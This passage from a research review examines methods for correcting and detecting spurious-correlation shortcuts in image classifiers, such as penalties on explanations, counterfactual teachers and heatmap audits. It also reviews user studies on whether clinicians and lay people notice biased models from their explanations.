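|---|---|---|---|
| No squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for the right region (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
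| Altered copies (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Every method recovered most of the lost accuracy on the digits. On the clothing, input gradients, influence functions and altered copies brought the network back to roughly the accuracy of one trained without the squares, but rewarding the network for relying on the garment did not help. In another experiment, Friedrich and colleagues started the corrections only after 50 rounds of ordinary training, when the network already relied on the squares. All the methods except influence functions and contextual decomposition could still repair it.

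Each penalty most improved the type of explanation it acted on. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the square each type of explanation highlighted. For the uncorrected digit network, input gradients highlighted 23%, GradCAM 39% and LIME 60%. Training with the gradient penalty reduced these figures to 0%, 13% and 32%, and training with the GradCAM penalty reduced them to 12%, 1.5% and 33%. The network trained with the gradient penalty was as accurate as one that had never seen a square, so LIME probably overstated its remaining reliance on the square. Researchers could not have known which explanation to believe without a test set in which the shades are random.

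There was no such certainty with the skin lesions, and no method improved accuracy there. The GradCAM penalty cut the highlighted share of the patches from 35% to 1% when measured with GradCAM, and from 64% to 35% when measured with LIME. Friedrich and colleagues take such reductions as proof that the corrections work, but the accuracy figures do not confirm that the network's behaviour changed. After they used the gradient penalty to correct for the patches, a heatmap highlighted the dark corners of the image, which nobody had marked. This resembles the scanner example, where a penalty on the tag moved the weight to the dark border, an unmarked proxy.

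### Guiding models with boxes on photographs

A planted square has sharp edges and is easy to separate from the object, which is rarely true of the background in a photograph. Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, worked with two large collections of everyday photographs in 2023, using boxes around the objects as masks. They combined several kinds of explanation with four losses:

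- The L1 loss pulls the heatmap towards filling the box evenly and being empty outside it.
- Per-pixel cross-entropy rewards attribution inside the box and ignores the rest.
- A generalised form of Ross and colleagues' penalty punishes attribution outside the box and ignores the inside.
- The energy loss, which Rao and colleagues introduced as a loss, maximises the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.

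The energy loss gave the highest share of attribution inside the box, and the L1 loss gave the best overlap with the box. Both results are expected, because the energy loss maximises that share and the L1 loss rewards a heatmap that fills the box. A more informative finding is that, although the box always contains some background, the energy loss concentrated attribution on the object, while the L1 loss tended to spread it over the whole box.

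All the explanation methods could guide a network at its last layer. For detailed heatmaps of the input, explanations built into the network worked best. Rao and colleagues used B-cos networks, which are designed so that each pixel's contribution to the output can be calculated exactly. The best of these placed 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes, with a classification score (F1) of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for a standard network. These figures favour built-in explanations over post hoc ones, but they measure where the attribution lies, not whether the model would work on images with a new background.

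Better focus usually reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary test photographs. A rider is good evidence for a bicycle as long as the photographs often show people on bicycles, but guidance trains the network to rely less on such context.

### Whether the masks need to be right

A correction can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the correction's content. The strongest evidence comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often rely on the question alone. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" when asked about a banana's color without using the picture. One test set, VQA-CPv2, therefore changes how common each answer is between training and testing. HINT and a related method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), train a model to rely on the image regions that people consider important, and both raised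 accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with wrong masks. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so that the regions people considered least important counted most. In other versions they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn in every pass through the data.

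| Importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The model without such training scored 40.1%. Statistical tests found no difference between the right and wrong masks, and models trained with either kind mostly got the same questions right.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss made it harder for the model to fit the training data. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, and the model relied less on the question alone when answering. When each answer was as common in testing as in training, the same methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test their explanation, they dropped the masks and penalised the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. Applying this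 penalty to 1% of the training data raised accuracy to 48.9%.

The importance scores in these experiments came from people, so the objection applies to any reported gain that lacks a comparison with wrong masks, whether the experts were simulated or human. Friedrich and colleagues made this comparison on digit images with planted squares. Their wrong masks marked a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, which touched neither the digit nor the square and should have had no effect. With contextual decomposition, accuracy on the digits rose by 17.8 points with the wrong masks and by 18.2 with correct ones, so almost none of the gain depended on the mask being correct. The corresponding gains were 3.3 and 19.9 points with the gradient penalty, and 0.3 and 20.0 with altered copies. In this benchmark, Shrestha and colleagues' objection therefore counts heavily against contextual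 decomposition and hardly at all against the other two methods.

In *VISFIS* (2022), Ying, Hase and Bansal returned to visual question answering with a method that passed the test. They trained the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant regions, to attach little importance to unimportant regions, and to produce explanations that agree with the human ones. They changed how common the answers were in three datasets, as in VQA-CPv2, and measured accuracy on the changed data.

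| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| VISFIS, correct masks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VISFIS, random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Models trained with random masks did worse than models trained on labels alone, so the gain must have come from the content of the correct masks. The gain was largest on CLEVR-XAI, where a program generated both the pictures and the masks. It was smallest on VQA-HAT, where the masks came from people who had used a mouse to uncover parts of a blurred picture. Noisier masks may explain the difference, but the datasets also differ in size and difficulty. Ying and colleagues also tested HINT and SCR, which gained about a point or less on CLEVR-XAI and lost accuracy on the other two datasets, except that HINT gained 0.2 points on GQA.

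Rao and colleagues ran a further control with bird pictures. In the training pictures, land birds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water, so the labels fit either task, recognising the bird or recognising the background. They trained some networks to attend to the inside of a box around the bird and others to attend to the outside, with boxes for only 1% of the pictures. They then tested the networks on pictures of waterbirds on land. The unguided network classified 43% of these pictures by the bird. Guidance towards the bird raised this to 56%, only slightly better than guessing between two answers, and guidance towards the background lowered it to 37%. A pure regularisation effect would have moved both kinds of network in the same direction.

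Researchers cannot infer from better explanations alone that a model will generalise. Ying and colleagues examined four million answers and found that agreement between the model's explanation and the human one correlated with correct answers only when the model's explanation was also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, accuracy rose from about 12% for those that agreed least with people to about 90% for those that agreed most. Among the least faithful, agreement made practically no difference to accuracy. They also tried to predict which models would do well on changed data. Ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with performance on that data, and adding measures of whether models were right for the right reasons did not improve the prediction.

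### A teacher who judges generated images

Experts cannot use a mask to correct every wrong reason. Pathologists distinguish growing from primordial follicles in rat ovaries by the layers of cells around the egg cell. Growing follicles are also usually larger, so a classifier can do well by judging size. An expert who knows this cannot mark a region to exclude size, because size is a property of the whole follicle.

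*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses altered images to show which features a classifier relies on. An image generator alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the two images and judges whether the feature that really defines the class has changed. For example, if a primordial follicle has only become larger, the defining feature is the same, so the altered image enters the training data with its original label, "primordial". The classifier then trains again. The teacher only has to judge pairs of images and does not need to know in advance what the spurious feature is.

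Bender and colleagues averaged accuracy over four groups of images (each class with and without the spurious feature). This average rose from 65.9% to 83.9% for follicles and from 55.3% to 78.7% for detecting tumours in tissue from different hospitals. One competing method did better on the tumours (81.3%), but it used perfect information about which images contained the spurious feature. A large network already trained on pathology images gained only 3 to 5 points, compared with 23 for a small network trained from scratch.

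Most of these results come from an *oracle*, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) described an earlier version of the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. They called the oracle "rather theoretical", since anyone who had such data should train the model on them directly, but used it because it makes large experiments possible and reproducible. They reported that human feedback gave comparable results in one experiment.

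The 2025 study compared four teachers on images of a grey square against a grey background. The square's brightness defines the class, and the background's brightness is the spurious feature. An oracle, a human and a program with correct masks all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. A teacher who accepted or rejected images at random lowered its accuracy to chance. The human teacher only had to see whether a square had changed brightness, so the result gives little evidence of how well a pathologist would do with follicles.

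The random teacher shows that the judgements matter, but it is a harsh control because it puts wrong labels into the training data. For a fairer comparison, Bender and colleagues altered images at random with the same kind of generator and no teacher. Training on these images raised accuracy on a harder version of the square images only from 51.1% to 54.9%, compared with 94.5% with the oracle, and had no effect on accuracy for the tumours or follicles. The method of generating the altered images also has to be good, since accuracy on the tumours did not improve with any of three alternative methods.

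### Incomplete and mistaken corrections

Teso and Kersting assumed that corrections were correct and complete, and noted that real ones may be neither. Friedrich and colleagues tested incomplete masks by marking only the top half of each square. Compared with full masks, the gain from the gradient penalty barely fell on the digits, from 19.9 points to 19.6, but fell from 31.1 to 24.2 on the clothing. The gain from altered copies fell much further, from 20.0 points to 6.7 on the digits and from 29.4 to 3.4 on the clothing, because every copy still contained half of the square. Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete and correct masks as nearly on par, but the gap on the clothing images is too large for that.

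One of their results is hard to explain. Rewarding the model for looking at the right region gained 21 points on the clothing when the mask covered only the top half of each garment, but nothing when the mask covered the whole garment. The method's success evidently depends on something other than how complete the mask is.

Masks can also be too large. Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by up to 50%. This hardly affected networks trained with the energy loss, but the heatmaps became steadily worse with the L1 loss, which pushes them to fill the box.

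Half a square or an oversized box still marks the right place. Marking a genuine sign of disease as irrelevant would be a more serious error. Friedrich and colleagues did not test this, because their meaningless masks avoided the digit as well as the square. Bar Oz and colleagues give worst-case limits, which do not show how much damage such an error usually does. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments by Bender, Satriani and their colleagues, the simulated teachers were either reliable or entirely random, so none resembled a pathologist who is wrong about one image in ten, and always about the same kind of image. Bender and colleagues also choose the final model by the share of its generated images that the teacher accepts, so a consistent mistake would affect both the training and the choice of model.

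Simulated experts also have no trouble noticing the fault. In Friedrich and colleagues' main comparison, every training image came with a mask of the square, whether or not any explanation had revealed it. The uncorrected network relied on the square, but its GradCAM heatmap for a representative digit image did not highlight it, so a person who saw only that heatmap would have found nothing to correct.

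## Tests of whether explanations reveal wrong reasons

The heatmap that missed a planted square in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment was a single example, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined such failures systematically in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Earlier results conflicted. In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, yet people who used explanations to look for a model's errors often struggled. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that in the successful cases, the researchers usually knew or suspected the spurious feature beforehand. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag, and they asked whether explanations would lead her to the tag.

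### Models with a confirmed fault

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a spurious feature to the training images of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The feature was a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

A network may ignore a planted feature, so they measured each network's reliance on it with a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the feature and that the network assigned to other classes, added the feature, and calculated the fraction that the network then assigned to the class paired with the feature in training. If adding a tag made the network classify 90 out of 100 X-rays of older children as "before puberty", the score would be 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above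 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features. The score depends only on the network's behaviour, so explanations can be judged against it.

### What the heatmaps showed

Adebayo and colleagues then tested the heatmaps with three comparisons. The first tested detection of a known feature. They gave the spurious network an image with the feature and compared its heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the feature, so high similarity is good. The second imitated a user who does not know about the feature, by comparing the heatmaps of the spurious and normal networks on images without it. High similarity is bad here, because the heatmaps would give the user no cause for concern. The third tested for false alarms by comparing the two networks' heatmaps on images with the feature. High similarity is bad here too, because the normal network then appears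 to rely on the feature.

They considered a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known feature | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
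| Blur, known feature | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an image, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop keeps only positive signals as it traces the output back to the pixels. All four methods highlighted the tag moderately or strongly when the X-ray had one, and the results for the stripes were similar. They mostly missed the blur. However, another table in the appendix lists much higher values (0.49 to 0.92) for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, so it is unclear how badly the methods failed on blur.

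Guided Backprop was best at highlighting a known tag, but its heatmaps also changed least between the two networks. Earlier research had found that methods of this kind respond little to a network's higher layers.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal the tag to someone who sees only untagged X-rays. The scores do not show this directly, because for three of the methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which means the spurious network's heatmaps looked different from the normal network's. But an engineer with only one network cannot make this comparison, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

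False alarms matter more for anyone who wants to correct a model. Adebayo and colleagues also found considerable similarity between the normal networks' heatmaps of tagged images and the ideal, tag-only heatmap. With input gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network scored 0.76 for similarity and the network that relied on the tag scored 0.71. An expert who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network needed correcting. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) reports a related weakness in LIME and SHAP, two widely used post hoc methods. On synthetic data, their explanations tended to justify the model's output after the fact instead of reflecting how the model reached it, particularly when the data contained spurious correlations.

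### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's score for a class depends on a concept. The user chooses the concept and supplies example images of it. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these images from others, and calculates how the class score changes along that direction. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and these regions were the concepts.

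When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as an additional concept, TCAV showed that the network relied on it. TCAV did not detect the blur even when it was supplied as a concept. With only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the spurious and normal networks. This null result is weaker evidence than a positive finding, since a test on a handful of concepts can easily miss a difference. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but to detect reliance on a hospital tag, somebody has to think of testing for it.

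A method called ACE is meant to remove that need by cutting images into segments and treating the segments as concepts. In Adebayo and colleagues' trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The last type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, the spurious network's most influential training images included more tagged ones. To discover this, a user must choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A common quality measure for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the examined image. This share rose when the network relied on the spurious feature, so the measure could give "illusory confidence" in a faulty model. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) presents a newer method that also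 marks the influential regions within the training images. To test whether it reveals a patch planted in pictures of dogs, the researchers still start with pictures of ships to which they have added the same patch.

### The blinded study

Two hundred people then judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. By their own description, 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field, while 52 had no familiarity with it. Adebayo and colleagues told one group that the model might rely on spurious features and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

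| Participants saw | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned of possible spurious features and also saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. Those who were warned but saw no explanation rated it above the normal model. Among participants who had not been warned, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. However, a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not keep a faulty model out of use.

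Whether someone recommends a model is also an indirect measure of whether they have noticed a fault in it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, mention that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have noticed the fault and not minded it.

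The study is better evidence about what people notice than about how expertise helps them. Anyone can judge that a text tag does not make a dog a beagle, so the participants had the relevant knowledge and mainly lacked a reason to suspect the tag. A radiologist inspecting a model that estimates bone age could be in the same position. Long experience with X-rays might make the radiologist quicker to suspect a tag, or so used to tags that they overlook them. Only experiments with clinicians can settle which is true.

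### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They first pointed out that the measures cannot show which type of explanation is better, because similarity between heatmaps and similarity between concept rankings have different units. The measures can also fail to expose a useless explanation. In a test with simple shapes, an ideal heatmap scored 1.000 for detecting a known stripe, and random noise scored 0.965.

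Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing. Using many networks prevents the classifier from learning only the peculiarities of one pair.

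The planted features were a square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The ranges in the table cover all three:

| Type of explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The most surprising results came from images that neither contained the spurious feature nor belonged to the class it accompanied. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified the faulty networks from heatmaps of these images at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the fault in the heatmaps. Learning a spurious feature evidently changes how a network processes unrelated images.

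This result shows that explanations can contain traces of an unknown fault, but it does little to help the engineer with the arthritis network. To build the classifier, she would need dozens of networks with the same fault and dozens without it, so she would already have to know about the tag. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each planted feature, so it is unclear whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on stripes. The label "spurious" would also not identify the feature to correct, so an expert could not use it to draw a mask.

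### Altered images and example images

Sixt and colleagues tested whether people could identify the features a model used from two other kinds of explanation. They generated pictures of two classes of abstract block animals, Peekies and Stretchies, which differ in leg position. Colour and block shape also correlated with the class, and the network relied somewhat on both. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's output. One group saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changes until the output changes. Another saw concepts discovered by an algorithm, shown as example images with highlighted regions. The comparison group saw no explanation, only 50 images sorted by the network's output.

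| Correct answers | All attributes | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images only | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. Participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and a highlighted animal does not show whether its colour, shape or posture matters. Counterfactuals were no better overall than the sorted images, but they made the colour much easier to find. The background also shifted slightly in the altered images, about a tenth as much as the animal's colour did, and some participants wrongly took this as a sign that the background mattered. The researchers listed the five attributes, so participants did not have to think of colour themselves, as real users would have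 to.

People can also misjudge an explanation when the fault is visible. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that classified images of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with five example images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI had used the background. An instruction video warned participants that overly similar examples raise doubts about whether the AI would work on other images.

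Participants rated the AI's performance at 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. When the person's distance from the tracks varied across the examples, participants on average gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, thus rewarding an AI that ignored a relevant feature and used an irrelevant one. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may answer the easier question of whether the background matters to danger, and then disregard the background. An earlier study by Müller, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found that participants did not distinguish usefully general concepts from wrong ones. The 2026 participants were novices, and railway staff might respond differently.

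### Tests since 2025

Most recent tests still name the suspected feature in advance. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes networks that detect fluid around the lungs. Their training data correlated the X-ray view with the diagnosis to ten different degrees. Changing only the view in the test images revealed that the networks relied on it, which their accuracy had not shown, but the researchers had chosen to test the view. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) starts from known sensitive attributes. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the researchers tell participants that the models have learned spurious correlations and ask them to mark the suspect concepts. These methods can confirm a suspicion, which is consistent with Adebayo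 and colleagues' advice to examine images that contain the suspected feature.

Other methods look for patterns across many explanations. SpRAy computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested it on small datasets, most of which had 1,000 images, with only ten in each group that broke the spurious pattern. When background brightness was the spurious feature, SpRAy separated the images almost perfectly. It did much worse with a watermark of varying opacity. In one version of that dataset, only 20% of the 30 images in a supposed minority cluster belonged there, and in the other version Delzer and Bender found no usable clusters. They also found none for a network that relied on gender to recognise blond hair.

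Even the successes took extensive tuning, and the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand because automatic clustering failed. They doubt that someone who did not know the spurious feature could have obtained the same results.

Some of SpRAy's failures show that it can find features nobody planned. In tissue images from two hospitals, it grouped a few images by a black bar that happened to appear only in healthy samples. In the hair experiment, it often grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these groupings as distractions from the features they had chosen, but an engineer looking for unknown faults would want to see them. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether the networks relied on the bar or the background.

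Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) obtained a more favourable result for sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They collected the moments that mattered to a classifier's predictions and looked for sounds that recurred among them. On datasets where they controlled the spurious correlations, they report that the method reliably uncovered the ones the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause. An auditor does not need to suspect laughter beforehand. However, laughter is a distinct event that people can recognise, so it resembles the hospital tag more than the blur.

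*UNMASK* (2026) adds a behavioural check for text classifiers. Suppose the word "free" is a candidate shortcut for spam. The method tests whether the classifier labels legitimate messages as spam more often when they contain the word. Only candidates that pass this test go on to a more demanding one with altered texts. This guards against explanations that wrongly flag a word as a shortcut, but it requires training cases that contain the word and are not labelled spam. There are no such cases when a feature matches the label every time, as the hospital tag did in the worked example.

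When a method finds unusual behaviour in a model, someone still has to judge whether that behaviour is wrong. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a medical model may behave unusually because it has learned something clinically valid that it rarely uses. A cluster of strange heatmaps could therefore come from a scanner artefact or from a rare disease, and telling which often requires a domain expert to inspect the cases.

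## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong reasons

Lay participants often miss a spurious feature when they have no reason to suspect it. Clinicians might do better with medical images because they know which parts of an X-ray bear on a diagnosis. American regulators have relied on this assumption. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, most of them at Michigan, tested the assumption in an experiment published in JAMA in December 2023.

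### Heatmaps of biased models

The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. In a web survey, they read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). As The Hospitalist describes, the first two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline, the next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six sets of predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

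Each participant saw one of three biased models. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, defines the biases. One model always predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, another always predicted heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always predicted COPD when the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter. Each model gave standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

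The researchers designed the heatmaps to make the fault obvious. For the pneumonia bias, they trained a network to predict age and presented its heatmap as the explanation of a pneumonia prediction. The heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density and left the lungs largely unmarked. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the heart-failure heatmap highlighted body fat.

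Without AI, the participants were right in 73% of their judgements. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| Predictions from | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The researchers had expected the heatmaps to restore part of the lost accuracy. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. A small benefit is possible, but participants who saw the heatmaps still did much worse than they had without AI. Most of the loss was in specificity, because participants diagnosed diseases the patients did not have, as the biased models encouraged them to do.

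Few participants had a reason to inspect the heatmaps for faults. About two thirds did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased with respect to patient demographics, and only 31.6% had ever used a clinical decision-support tool, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. They resembled the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study who were not warned.

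A clinician who sees highlighted bones also has to work out that the model is responding to their density, that density indicates age, and that age is deciding the answer. Even then the clinician may not object. Unlike the image filter, which has no medical meaning, age and obesity are reasonable to consider, since old age makes pneumonia more likely and obesity makes heart failure more likely. The error was that one of these factors decided the diagnosis, and a heatmap is poorly suited to showing that.

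The experiment measured diagnoses, so it does not show how many participants noticed the fault. Some may have noticed that the heatmap was odd and still given weight to the prediction, while others may have ignored the heatmap and reached the right diagnosis from the laboratory results.

Heatmaps also seem to add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

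### Where physicians look when advice is unsafe

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether physicians examine explanations at all. Nineteen intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital's simulation suite. Each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. An experimenter playing the nurse asked the physician for doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the physician confirmed or changed the doses.

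The AI was fictitious. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe by choosing extreme overdoses or underdoses. Four explanations appeared around each recommendation:

- a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of a dose change on short-term mortality
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the three most influential training cases

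Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. An explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. For the vasopressor, their final doses differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. Part of that gap arises because the unsafe doses were extreme. For fluid, the differences were about the same, at 155 millilitres per hour for unsafe advice and 171 for safe advice.

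Nagendran and colleagues showed physicians the same explanations for a patient whether the AI's advice was safe or unsafe, so the explanations could hardly have helped them tell the difference. The physicians had also chosen a dose before they saw the AI's, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own. The experiment therefore tests whether physicians turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, and gives no clear sign that they do. It does not test whether a bad explanation would alert them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* does include a small trial of deliberately faulty explanations.

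Afterwards the physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings did not correlate with how much the physicians had looked at each type of explanation, so clinicians' reports that explanations are useful are weak evidence that they rely on them.

### Recommendations and flags

Clinicians can also follow a model's wrong reason when the decision lies partly outside medicine. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

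The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. They also trained a language model, GPT-2, on 2,000 short sentences to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received its output as a recommendation to call the police or send medical help. Others saw only a flag when the model detected a risk of violence. Other groups received no advice or used an unbiased model.

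The table shows odds ratios. A value of 1.54 means that the odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 1 means no difference. For Muslim men, the comparison is with summaries that did not mention religion.

| Participants and caller | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
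| Clinicians, Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant disparities, and they did so in both groups. Clinical expertise gave no significant protection. This result is weaker evidence about medical knowledge than it may seem, because judging from a phone call whether someone will become violent is not a strictly medical task. Adam and colleagues compare this judgment to decisions about restraining a patient or calling hospital guards.

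Decisions stayed fair when the biased model only raised flags, probably because participants ignored the flags rather than because they recognised the bias. When the model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of calling them rose by a factor of 2.82 and non-experts' by 3.82. When it only raised a flag, the factors were 0.87 and 0.99, so the flags had no detectable influence.

Clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags, by a factor of 1.57, which suggests that they could tell a good model from a bad one. The biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found this excessive. If so, they noticed that there were too many alarms but not that race was behind them. The confidence intervals for the unbiased model (1.04 to 2.38) and the biased model (0.57 to 1.33) also overlap, so the difference may be partly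 due to chance.

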